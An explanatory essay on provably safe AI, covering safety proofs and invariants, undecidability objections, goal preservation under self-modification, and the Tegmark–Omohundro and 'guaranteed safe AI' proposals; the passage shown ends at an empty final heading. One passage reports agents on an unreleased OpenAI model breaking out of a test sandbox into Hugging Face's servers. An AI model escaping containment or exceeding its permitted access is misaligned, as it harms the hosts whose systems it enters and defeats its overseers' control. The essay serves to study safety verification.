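# What "provably safe" AI could mean: proof, assumptions and the beliefs of those responsible

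## What does it mean to prove that a system is safe?

Proving that a system is safe means showing mathematically, from stated assumptions, that it will never do certain harmful things. Engineers have long used such proofs for software whose failure would have serious consequences, such as train scheduling software and the core of an operating system. Some AI researchers want developers to use proofs as well as trials to show that an AI system stays within set limits. This has become more practical now that AI systems can write proofs themselves. The journalist Cade Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that start-ups and large laboratories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are building AI to prove software correct, and that such systems might do in hours or days what takes human experts years.

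A proof is a finite chain of statements. Each is either an assumption, which the proof takes as given, or a consequence of earlier statements by a rule of logic. The last statement is the theorem. A theorem can be about a computer program, just as it can be about a triangle, because the program's instructions fix exactly what it does on every input. Proving a program safe also requires a safety specification, which states precisely which behaviour or outcomes are acceptable. Metz points out that somebody has to write the specification before any AI can begin on the proof, and that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once real people use the program.

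Long proofs tend to contain mistakes, so mathematicians and programmers increasingly write them in a formal language, such as Lean, that a computer can check. A small part of Lean's code, the kernel, checks that a proof has no gaps. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that dates from 1859. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, more than anybody could read. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the organisation that develops Lean ran its checker on the code and declared full confidence in the proof a day after the announcement. This kind of checker serves as the verifier when a theorem is about a system and its specification.

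A verifier checks whether the theorem follows from the assumptions, but not whether the assumptions are true. Every safety proof therefore guarantees only that the system is safe to a specified degree if the assumptions hold.

### A tank that cannot overflow

A simple example is a water tank that holds 100 units. A pump adds at most 5 units per time step. At the start of each step, a controller reads the level and switches the pump off for that step if the reading is 95 or more. Otherwise, the pump may run. People may draw water at any time. The safety specification is that the level never exceeds 100 units.

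Nobody can prove this by following the tank through time, since it may run for any number of steps and people may draw water in endlessly many patterns. The usual method is to find an invariant. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, describe an invariant as a property of the system's states that holds at the start, that no step destroys, and that excludes a violation. For the tank, the statement "the level is at most 100" will do:

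- **Start.** The operator begins with at most 100 units in the tank.
- **Step.** Suppose the level is at most 100 when a step begins. If the reading is 95 or more, the pump is off, nothing enters, and the level stays at or below 100. If the reading is below 95, the level is below 95 too, and adding at most 5 units leaves it below 100.
- **Exclusion.** An overflow would require a level above 100, which contradicts the invariant.

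The invariant holds at the start and each step preserves it, so it holds after any number of steps. This reasoning, called mathematical induction, lets a few lines of proof cover infinitely many futures because each line concerns only a single state or a single step, regardless of what came before.

In this example the invariant is the same as the specification. More often the specification is too weak to guarantee that it will still hold after the next step, and the hard part is finding a stronger invariant. Suppose the pump responds to the controller one step late. A tank at 98 with the pump still running satisfies "at most 100", but the next level may be 103, so the step part of the proof fails. The delay also makes the design unsafe, because a tank at 94 with the pump running can climb to 99 and then, before the switch takes effect, to 104. Lowering the cut-off from 95 to 90 fixes the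 design. The invariant that proves the new design safe is that the level is at most 100 and, whenever the pump is about to run, at most 95. The limit of 95 holds because the pump runs only if the reading one step earlier was below 90, and at most 5 units can have entered since.

### What the tank proof assumed

The original proof is short enough to go through line by line in search of everything it takes as given:

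- The level at the start is at most 100.
- The pump adds at most 5 units in a step, and nothing when it is off.
- Water enters by no other route, such as rain or a second pipe.
- The reading equals the true level.
- The controller takes a reading in every step, and the pump responds at once.
- The device runs the same program that the proof describes.

Most of these statements make up a small world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The specification needs the same scrutiny, because a system can meet it and still be unsafe. If the tank's floor were cracked, the tank could flood the building while its level stayed below 100, and the theorem would still be true.

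If the sensor reads 3 units low, it shows 94.9 when the true level is 97.9. That reading is below the cut-off, so the pump runs for another step and the level rises to 102.9. The tank overflows although the proof contains no error, because the proof covers only tanks whose readings are correct.

An engineer who distrusts the sensor can replace the assumption with a weaker one, for example that the reading is never more than 3 units too low. The cut-off must then drop to 92, because a reading below 92 guarantees only that the level is below 95. In general, if the cut-off is *c*, the pump adds at most *a* units in a step and the sensor reads at most *e* units low, the tank is safe whenever *c* + *a* + *e* ≤ 100. The weaker assumption reduces the usable capacity, because the pump stops earlier even when the sensor works perfectly. It can also still be false, for example if the sensor is stuck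 at 50. Kang and Kim sort the conditions behind any safety proof into four kinds, one of which is the match between the model and the deployed device.

### Why passed tests do not add up to a proof

Tests might not have exposed the faulty sensor. Suppose the pump adds exactly 5 units whenever it runs and nobody draws water. The engineers try starting levels of 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 100. All twenty-one trials end with the level at exactly 100, because the pump runs at 95, where the sensor shows 92, and stops at 100, where it shows 97. But if the level starts at 2.9, it reaches 97.9 and then rises to 102.9 on the twentieth step. Three-fifths of all possible starting levels lead to an overflow, but the engineers tested none of these.

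The difficulty comes from the logical form of the claim. Kang and Kim write Viol(*P*, *x*, *s*) for the statement that program *P*, run on input *x* for *s* steps, has broken its specification. Anyone can check this by running the program for *s* steps. To say that *P* is safe is to say that Viol(*P*, *x*, *s*) is false for every *x* and every *s*. Logicians call a claim that a finite check gives the same result in every case a Π₁ statement. Its denial, that the program breaks its specification for some *x* and *s*, is a "there exists" claim, or Σ₁ statement. One example, called a witness, is enough to prove a Σ₁ statement, so a single overflow refutes the claim that *P* is safe. A passed test covers only one pair of *x* and *s*, and no finite list of such examples proves a Π₁ statement unless the list is known to be complete.

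The claim that a sentence has a proof is, by contrast, a Σ₁ statement, with the proof as the witness. Kang and Kim use this difference to compare two events of 2026. In July, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of an isolated test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents combined vulnerabilities that no test had covered. In October, OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts from an internal model. In both cases, a statistical model proposed candidates and a mechanical check kept those that worked. An attacker or a mathematician needs only one candidate to work, whereas a defender needs every possible attack to fail.

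Kang and Kim prove that an AI, however clever, cannot in general establish that a program is safe by searching for violations and finding none. For any computable way of proposing inputs and any computable rule for giving up, the search will report "no violation found" for infinitely many unsafe programs. A better way of proposing inputs finds more of the violations that exist, but it doesn't remove this limit.

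How much this matters depends on where the programs come from. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, generated 2.2 million short random programs, of which about 1.6 percent were unsafe. An 8-step test missed 30 percent of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, while tests of 128 steps or more missed none, whatever the program's length. Random programs seldom delay their violations, but a programmer can easily write one that does. Pérez-Acle also ran a program designed to misbehave once it found a square number of at least one million, which first happened at step 1,001. Passing a long test is therefore decent evidence that a program is safe if nobody wrote it with the test in mind, but poor evidence if an opponent wrote it.

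### The objection from undecidability

If tests cannot establish safety, proofs must, but a well-known objection is that computer science has ruled such proofs out. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually halts. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies this result to safety. For any program *T*, one can write a new program that first runs *T* and then does something that harms people. The new program does harm if and only if *T* halts. A procedure that could recognise every harmful program would therefore solve Turing's halting problem, so no such procedure exists.

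Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, generalises the point. No procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), a proposal for teaching the theorem and its applications, concludes that guarantees from verification, including verification of "aligned" AI, "can never be total".

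These theorems are correct, but they concern a procedure that must give the right answer for all programs. As Kang and Kim reply, a particular program can still have a safety proof, just as mathematicians can prove particular theorems without a general method for recognising them. For example, the tank controller's proof took three lines. Even Yampolskiy (2020), who argues in *On Controllability of AI* that nobody will be able to control advanced AI fully, grants that one can verify a tic-tac-toe program from its source code.

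A much harder example comes from the study of Turing machines, the simplified computers with which Turing framed his result. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) finds the longest run of any machine that has five internal states and eventually halts. This required proving whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, and the proof assistant Coq has checked the proof. No single procedure can decide this for every machine, so the team wrote many partial ones and proved the remaining 13 machines individually. Almost all the partial procedures work like the tank proof. They enclose every configuration the machine can reach in a larger set that contains no halting configuration and that no step leaves. In 2016, Alfonseca and colleagues cited about 40 unsettled five-state machines to show how hard containment would be in practice, and all of them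 have since been settled by proof.

By 30 October 2026, 608 essentially different six-state machines remained undecided, according to bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)*. The safety of a small program can depend on a hard mathematical problem. Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, is true. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 744-state machine that encodes the Riemann hypothesis in a similar way. Nobody could prove that this machine runs forever until November 2026, when Alpöge's proof settled the question.

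Researchers found the unsettled six-state machines by listing every possibility, whereas engineers designing a system can choose programs whose proofs are easy. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) make this freedom central to their reply to the objection. Combining proven components only in ways that preserve the property in question produces an unlimited supply of systems that are also proven to have it. They recommend building AI this way rather than training an arbitrary model and trying to verify it afterwards.

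In one construction, Melo and colleagues place a filter behind a model. A judge function inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The cut-off in the tank does the same job. Below 95, a neural network that nobody understands could control the pump and the proof would still hold, because it relies only on the pump being off at 95 and above. The filter also requires that the model always finish, since otherwise there is no output to inspect. Melo and colleagues warn that an ordinary language model placed in an open-ended loop is no longer guaranteed to finish unless the designers limit the number of steps. They concede that the main difficulty is defining the judge.

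A verifier can use the same freedom by refusing whatever it cannot prove safe. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can work without a verdict on every program if it has a checkable class that contains everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, works this way. It rejects some safe programs, which programmers then have to rewrite.

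Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this kind of reply. Verification, they argued, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, while a superintelligent machine would use a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input. The language alone is no obstacle, since one can write the tank controller in any language. The breadth of the input is a more serious problem. The tank proof covers every pattern of use because at most 5 units can enter in a step. A system that acts on people or through the internet has no obvious comparable limit, and "harm" has no agreed formula. These are difficulties in writing the world model and the specification, and they would remain even if the halting problem had a solution.

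Some defenders of verification point out that Turing's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. This is true but helps little in practice. A machine with *n* bits of memory has up to 2ⁿ states, and although one could in principle inspect them all, nobody ever will for the billions of bits in an ordinary computer. There is also no shortcut that works for every program. Pérez-Acle considers a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. A checker that is right about all programs must, for some of them, take about as long as running the program to its time limit. The practical route for both finite and ideal machines is a proof, for example one that uses an invariant, that avoids going through the states one at a time.

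### Safe programs without a proof

Many particular programs have safety proofs, but not every safe program has one if the theory, meaning the axioms and rules the proof must use, is fixed in advance. Michel's *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009) contains a short example. Let *T* be a standard theory such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, and suppose that *T* is consistent, meaning that it does not prove a contradiction. Let *M* be a machine that lists the theorems of *T* one after another and halts if it finds the theorem "*M* never halts".

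Suppose *M* did halt. Then *T* would prove that *M* never halts. But *T* can also verify any finite run step by step, so it would prove that *M* does halt, and *T* would be inconsistent. Hence *M* never halts. *T* contains no proof of this, because *M* would otherwise have found the proof and halted. If *M* is connected to the tank so that the inlet opens for good should *M* ever halt, the tank is safe, but *T* cannot prove that it is.

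Such machines need not be enormous. Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson described one with 7,910 states in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016), and Blanchard and colleagues report a later one with 748, which halts only if it finds a contradiction in the axioms of set theory. The gap is always relative to a theory, and an extra assumption can supply the missing proof. The argument about *M*, for example, proves that *M* never halts if we assume that *T* is consistent.

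Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that a statement has a proof from given axioms if it is true in *every* mathematical structure that satisfies those axioms. A safety property actually holds if it is true in only one structure, the one in which the machine counts its steps with the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The theorem therefore doesn't support the claim of the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who with the physicist Max Tegmark has argued for provably safe systems, that it ensures a formal proof of any safety property that actually holds for a system. The axioms of arithmetic and set theory also fit structures that contain additional, "nonstandard" numbers, larger than all the ordinary ones. An appendix to *Curious properties of free hypergraph C\*-algebras* (2018) explains that a machine may halt in such a structure after a nonstandard number of steps, even though it never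 halts in reality. Michel's machine illustrates this. Because *T* does not prove that *M* runs forever, the completeness theorem itself implies that *M* halts in some structure that satisfies all the axioms of *T*.

Omohundro's claim holds in two narrower cases. A proof exists whenever safety follows logically from the stated assumptions, meaning that no structure satisfying them contains a violation. A proof also exists for any safe controller with a fixed, finite memory, considered by itself, because a complete table of its reachable states amounts to a proof, although the table for a real computer would be hopelessly long. His practical advice does not depend on Gödel. He argues that a complex system is very unlikely to be safe by accident, so designers should build it around an explicit formal model from the beginning. The tank's cut-off is a small example, since 95 is the highest setting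 at which the proof works.

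## What do people mean when they call an AI provably safe?

People have described very different theorems as proofs of safety, including one that an AI will keep its goals while it rewrites its own code and one that a DNA synthesiser cannot make a certain virus. People were also discussing provably safe AI before Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, and in one early dispute about it the two sides had different theorems in mind.

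### Keeping the same goals

In an October 2010 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel criticised the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wrote that many of its members believed work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, would probably end the human race unless it started from a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI". Goertzel complained that hardly anyone explained the word "provably", and suggested that an AGI is provably non-dangerous if its safety follows from mathematical arguments together with assumptions that "some responsible party" believes reasonable. That party might be the overwhelming majority of scientists, or it might be the Singularity Institute. Under this definition, two people can agree that an AI is safe if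 the assumptions hold, but disagree about whether it is provably safe because they trust different parties to judge those assumptions.

Goertzel doubted that anyone could produce such a proof. He thought "safety" was too vague to turn into a precise goal, and pointed out that a proof about a real machine could become irrelevant if physics were revised. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would be partly unpredictable. He thought his own design, GOLEM, might lead to provable safety, but it needed far too much computing power to build. He preferred to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, and develop a theory of their ethics from experiments.

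Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's best-known researcher, was mostly interested in a narrower theorem. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) reproduces his explanation of it from a 2005 mailing-list comment. He observed that no known algorithm could prove a processor design correct unaided within the age of the universe, but that a machine can verify such a proof if people choose the intermediate steps. He hoped that an AI could one day prove changes to its own code correct in a similar way. He did not regard proofs as certain, since the axioms might be inconsistent. He valued them because, if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten.

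*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) explains why this matters for an AI that changes itself many times. If each change has an independent probability *p* of corrupting the AI's goals, the goals survive *n* changes with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If testing misses an average of one disastrous change per million changes made, the goals have a 37 percent chance of surviving a million changes and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving ten million.

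Now suppose that the AI proves every change correct from the same axioms, and that there is a 10 percent chance that the axioms are false. The goals then survive with a probability of at least 90 percent, however many changes the AI makes, because the 10 percent risk applies to all the changes together. With these invented numbers, testing is better for about the first 105,000 changes, and proof is better after that. The calculation assumes that the hardware carries out each change correctly. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff rely for this on the highly deterministic environment of a computer chip, and random hardware faults would bring back a separate risk for each change.

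Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper deals mainly with a problem for an AI that acts only on proofs and tries to build a successor that does the same. To approve the successor, the AI needs to show that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, prevents this if both use the same axioms. It implies that a theory can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" only for statements that it already proves. The paper gives partial ways around this obstacle but leaves the problem open for an AI that reasons with probabilities.

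A theorem of this kind would show that the AI's later versions pursue the same goals as the first. It would not show that the goals are good or that pursuing them has good results, so an AI could provably preserve a harmful goal. Goertzel's objections about physics and vague human values therefore apply to a much larger claim than the one Yudkowsky explained in 2005. The confusion was understandable, because Yudkowsky wrote of "provably correct Friendly AI" in posts from 2008 without explaining it. MIRI first reported that it could find no example of him using the phrase "provably friendly", then added that a reader had found these posts.

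By 2013 MIRI's staff were trying to avoid such phrases, which they compared with "provably secure" in cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption system could also factor a very large number. Cryptographers called the system provably secure, although nobody had proved that factoring is hard. MIRI's position was that an AI with a proof of correctness might work and that one without a proof definitely wouldn't. The second claim is far stronger than the first, and the argument about repeated changes supports it only for an AI that rewrites itself very many times without proofs.

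### Harm that the laws of physics rule out

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to prove things about both the AI and the machines through which it could do harm. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) distinguished this from proof in the weak sense of persuading a judge. He wants the laws of physics to make harm impossible, because even a superintelligent opponent cannot break those laws, just as it cannot prove a false theorem.

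The proposal starts from proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program comes with a formal proof that it meets a given specification, and the receiver checks the proof before running the program. The receiver doesn't need to trust the program's author, who may be a hostile AI. Tegmark and Omohundro add "provably compliant hardware", for example a processor that won't run any program without such a proof. They also describe "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks a proposed action against a formal rule before a device may carry it out. Other contracts would control changes to the rules, perhaps by requiring a vote.

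They illustrate the scheme with a terrorist group that uses an AGI to design a deadly virus, hires a laboratory to make the DNA and releases the virus from drones. Under their proposal, the design program would produce only designs with a proof that they are safe for humans. Data centres would run only certified programs, and neither the DNA synthesiser nor the drones would start without a proof. The release depends on several of these stages, so one working check could be enough to prevent it.

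People would write the specifications with help from AI, neural networks would discover the algorithms, and AI would also write the final code and the proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. In his talk, Tegmark described a small example. He and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers, and an automated tool then analyzed the network and wrote a Python program that did the same job. Tegmark and Liu proved in the verification language Dafny that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those that were not in the training data. They did not have to prove anything about the network, because the theorem is about the Python program.

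The plan also creates a problem for training, which requires running a network before anyone can prove what it does. If all powerful processors run only proven programs, developers can't use them to train new networks unless they can prove that the training run itself is harmless.

Tegmark and Omohundro give two arguments that their approach is the only path to controllable AGI. One relies on Gödel's completeness theorem and fails for the reasons given in the previous section. The other is that a clever adversary can manipulate evidence and beliefs about whether a system is safe, whereas a proof remains valid whoever produced it. A proof checker for the formal language Metamath takes only about 300 lines of Python, so people can inspect it thoroughly. This is a good reason to prefer proofs to other reassurance from an untrusted AI, but it applies only to the step from the assumptions to the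 theorem. Engineers still need evidence that a chip or a sensor behaves as the proof assumes, and an adversary can interfere with that evidence too.

Tegmark and Omohundro include much of this physical side in their list of open problems. Nobody yet has a general framework for bounding the error that arises when a proof treats a physical device as a computation. Sensors need to be trustworthy, and the hardware must detect tampering. For the hardware that checks proofs, they want a design that is provably safe "against specified levels of attack". That would be a conditional guarantee, with the attacker's abilities among its assumptions. It is weaker than physical impossibility, because a real attacker may have abilities that nobody specified.

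Tegmark ended his talk by proposing that governments ban AGI without provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds. He compared this with the rules for selling medicines. Regulators approve medicines that will cause side effects in some patients if the manufacturer can say roughly how many. Such a ban would require developers to state and justify a level of risk, which is a lower standard than making harm impossible.

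### Guaranteed safe AI

The fullest account of the quantitative version is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose seventeen authors include Tegmark and Omohundro. Dalrymple (2023) had already proposed combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs for ARIA, a British research funding agency. The 2024 paper treats earlier proposals as one family, including Stuart Russell's "provably beneficial" AI, which would learn what people want, and Yoshua Bengio's plan to bound the probability that an action does harm.

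A guaranteed safe AI, in this sense, comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues set three criteria:

- The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model.
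- The world model covers all potential future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximates them, so that it allows everything that can really happen and perhaps more.

A world model is necessary because most harm is not visible in an AI's output. Without one, a verifier can check only how outputs depend on inputs, for example that a chatbot never prints a certain word. It cannot check whether medical advice would injure the person who follows it, because that depends on facts about the person's body.

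An appendix to the paper states the definition mathematically:

- A policy π describes how the AI behaves. It takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability for each possible next action.
- A world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation.
- A safety specification ψ gives each pair of a policy and a world model a value ψ(π, *m*) between 0 and 1.
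- A verifier *V* computes or estimates that value. Its answer is a set of numbers, such as an interval.

The system qualifies if the verifier's answer lies within a permissible range, for example if every number in it is at least 0.99.

The world model returns a set of distributions because engineers often cannot justify a single one. They can give each face of a fair die a probability of one-sixth, but they may know what a stranger could do without having any sensible probabilities for it. Economists and philosophers call this Knightian uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a class of possible human behaviours and requiring the verifier to check the specification for each of them.

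In the water tank example from the previous section, suppose the inlet valve sometimes sticks open when the controller tries to switch off the pump. Engineers know only that this happens with probability at most 0.001 on each attempt, whatever happened before, and they have no probabilities for how people draw water. The world model therefore includes a distribution for every failure rate from 0 to 0.001 and every possible pattern of use. Let ψ be the lowest probability, across all these distributions, that the level stays at or below 100 for the next ten steps.

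The tank can overflow only if the valve sticks during a step when the controller needs it closed. There are at most ten such steps, so the probability of no overflow is at least 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.990. The verifier can therefore return the interval from 0.99 to 1. This qualifies the controller if the permissible range begins at 0.99, but the lower bound is too low if the range begins at 0.999. The guarantee also weakens with time, and after ten thousand steps the lower bound is almost zero. As one remedy, Dalrymple and colleagues propose deploying a system for a limited period, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

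The mathematical definition is easier to satisfy than the criteria in the main text because it takes a world model as given and does not require the model to resemble the world. For example, a tank controller whose sensor reads 3 units low could meet the definition with a model in which every reading is exact. The third criterion, about covering all relevant future effects, excludes such a model, but the verifier works only inside the model, so it cannot check that criterion.

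### How strong is the guarantee?

A yes-or-no proof shows that no future allowed by the world model breaks the specification. The proof for the original tank, whose valve never stuck, was of this kind. A sound probability bound shows that, according to the model, the chance of a violation is no greater than a stated number, such as the bound of about 1 percent for the tank with the unreliable valve.

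A guarantee in the limit is much weaker. It establishes only that an estimate would approach the correct value if the verifier ran forever. Suppose a system fails in one run out of 10,000, and a verifier estimates this rate by simulating runs at random. The estimate converges to the correct rate as the number of simulations grows. But after 1,000 simulations there is a 90 percent chance that the verifier has seen no failures, in which case its estimate is zero. The convergence theorem can't be used to work out how far the estimate is from the true rate when somebody has to decide whether to use the system.

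The appendix allows verifiers that keep calculating and return a new set of possible values at each time *t*. As printed, the paper's condition requires earlier sets to lie inside later ones, which would make the answers less precise over time. Each later set should instead lie inside the earlier ones. If every set also contains the true value, the operator can stop the verifier at any time and still have a sound bound.

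Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible components on three scales, according to how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions remain implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges use their intuition | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
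| 3 | Causal models fully audited by human experts | Hand-written, for limited properties | Test templates with randomised details |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Formal logic, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Automated attacks based on the system's responses |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in all possible worlds | Parts written by AI and audited by people | Automated attacks that also use internal states |
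| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | As level 6, with a search for likely failures first |
| 8 | | | As level 7, with a formula for what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | | | Sound bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | As level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

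Level 0 and level 5, the bottom and top of the world-model scale, both lack a model, but for opposite reasons. At level 0, nobody has stated what the system's safety depends on. At level 5, the specification holds in every possible world, so safety depends on nothing outside the system. Few useful properties of an AI that acts on people could reach level 5. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore expect designers to mix levels, using strict models of a machine's own components and looser ones of its social surroundings.

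"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" requires level 8 or above on the verifier scale for strong guarantees, but its definition also allows an "asymptotic guarantee", which corresponds to levels 6 and 7. A system could therefore count as guaranteed safe based on an estimate that has no known accuracy at any finite time. Level 8 also leaves room for attacks. If a verifier has covered 99 percent of all inputs without finding a failure, and inputs arrive evenly at random, at most 1 percent of them can cause one, but an attacker can choose an input from the remaining 1 percent every time. The name "guaranteed safe" fits levels 9 and 10 much better.

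The difference between levels 9 and 10 matters little for a formal proof, because a short program can check the proof whether or not people can read it. The responsible party could rely on an unreadable proof as much as on a short one, provided people can read the specification and the assumptions.

### What counts as harm

Somebody still has to write the specification, and Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate what this might involve with a definition of harm based on causal models. Such a model consists of variables and equations, and each equation determines a variable's value from the values of its causes. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, one changes its value and recalculates everything that depends on it, leaving everything else as it was. In simplified form, choosing *x* rather than *x*′ caused outcome *o* rather than *o*′ if choosing *x*′ would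 have led to *o*′.

The definition adds a utility between 0 and 1 for each outcome, and a default utility that represents what is normal or expected in the situation. An event causes harm if it meets two conditions:

- it leads to an outcome whose utility is below the default;
- some alternative event would have led to an outcome with a higher utility.

An AI might have to choose a treatment for a patient with a badly infected leg. Without treatment the patient dies, with a utility of 0. Amputation saves the patient's life, with a utility of 0.6. A more difficult operation would also save the leg, with a utility of 0.9. The hospital can perform both operations, so a better alternative exists whether the AI chooses amputation or does nothing, and the verdict depends entirely on the default.

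| Default utility | The AI chooses amputation (0.6) | The AI does nothing (0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1: the patient's health before the infection | Harm | Harm |
| 0.5: the usual result for such infections | No harm | Harm |
| 0: the result without treatment | No harm | No harm |

The patient, the decision and its consequences are the same in every row. With the lowest default, an AI that lets the patient die has harmed nobody, because the outcome's value of 0 is not below the default of 0. An AI could therefore be proven never to cause harm in this sense and still neglect every patient who would have died without treatment. With the highest default, even a treatment with a better result than usual counts as harm if a more effective one was available.

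Whether amputation counts as harm also depends on which alternatives are considered. If no surgeon can perform the difficult operation, the only alternative to amputation is death, and amputation is harmless under all three defaults. This agrees with the common view that a surgeon who removes a limb to save a life has not harmed the patient. But whoever writes the specification must decide whether sending the patient to a better hospital three hours away counts as an alternative, and must choose the figure of 0.6 for losing a leg, because neither can be derived from a theorem.

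The definition applies to an event once its outcome is known, but a safety specification has to apply beforehand. The specification might, for example, require the probability of causing harm to stay below one in a million. It would also have to treat a death as worse than a bruise, since both can fall below the default. Dalrymple and colleagues present the definition as a starting point and admit that it would be challenging to apply in a complex world model.

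### Why even "dog" is hard to define

Critics of the whole approach argue that such definitions don't connect to the real world. A causal model of the hospital contains a variable for the patient's condition, but an AI receives pictures, text and measurements. Even a much simpler concept than harm, such as "dog", is hard to define in terms of such data. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels is a list of about three million numbers. To prove that an AI recognises dogs, one would need a mathematical function that takes those numbers and gives the probability that people would say the picture shows a dog, and nobody knows how to write one. The best available substitute is a neural network trained on pictures of dogs, but if that network becomes the specification, a proof that the AI meets it shows only that the AI agrees with the network. A rule against helping terrorists to spread a virus involves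 several concepts that are harder to define than "dog".

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that concepts such as harm are vague and have disputed borderline cases. One of their responses is level 4 on the specification scale, where neural networks represent some of the concepts in a logical formula. This makes it possible to state the formula, but it doesn't answer the critics' objection, because the proof is then about whatever the network classifies as a dog or an injury, including its mistakes.

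Safety is easier to specify formally when it depends on something simpler than the concepts a system's parts use. Engineers cannot formally define what it means for a car's camera software to recognise a pedestrian, but they can define a collision using the positions of physical objects. The specification for the whole car therefore doesn't have to define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. The camera software can still make errors, so the world model must include an assumption about how often, and how badly, it misjudges what is in front of the car.

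Omohundro answers the critics with a more limited aim, which is to prevent the very worst outcomes. He believes that coarse constraints are enough for this, and that many of them are easy to state. For example, a biosafety board can list the permitted DNA sequences, and a DNA synthesiser can be restricted to those. The formal rule only has to compare strings of letters, so it doesn't need to define a dangerous virus. Dalrymple and colleagues give similar examples, including a computer that nobody can log into without the correct credentials and AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time.

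This is a convincing answer for machines with a narrow function. The proof establishes that the synthesiser follows the list, but the board is still responsible for whether the sequences on the list are safe. Tegmark and Omohundro's own term, "provably compliant", describes this more accurately than "provably safe". It's much harder to see what would go on the list for an AI that gives advice, since almost any sentence can be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another.

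For chatbots, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that the AI must never give advice that it *believes* to be harmful. This rule would not require a detailed model of each listener's life, but the verifier would need a reliable way to find out what the AI believes, and no such method exists for a system whose workings nobody understands. Another possibility is to learn the specification from human behaviour, but in most cases even unlimited data would fit several accounts of what people want, and the differences between them may matter for safety.

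The paper's worked examples become less exact as the tasks become more ambitious. One is an AI that translates programs from the language C into Rust. Its specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and to be free of certain kinds of security flaw. The world model has to describe only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Another example is an AI that diagnoses diseases. Its specification is to diagnose them precisely and recommend effective treatments, and its world model is "a model of the human body". This second example names a research problem but does not yet give a specification that a verifier could use.

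A rough substitute, such as using the number of complaints to a hospital to measure harm to its patients, might work under normal conditions, but an AI that tries hard to keep complaints low could discourage patients from complaining. Economists call this Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate if the AI is good at planning. They add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do, and that AI can help people criticise and compare proposed specifications. Both points are fair, but a vague objective does more damage to a guarantee than to an ordinary training method, because nobody offers the training method as proof of safety.

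### Warning of danger without asking for proof

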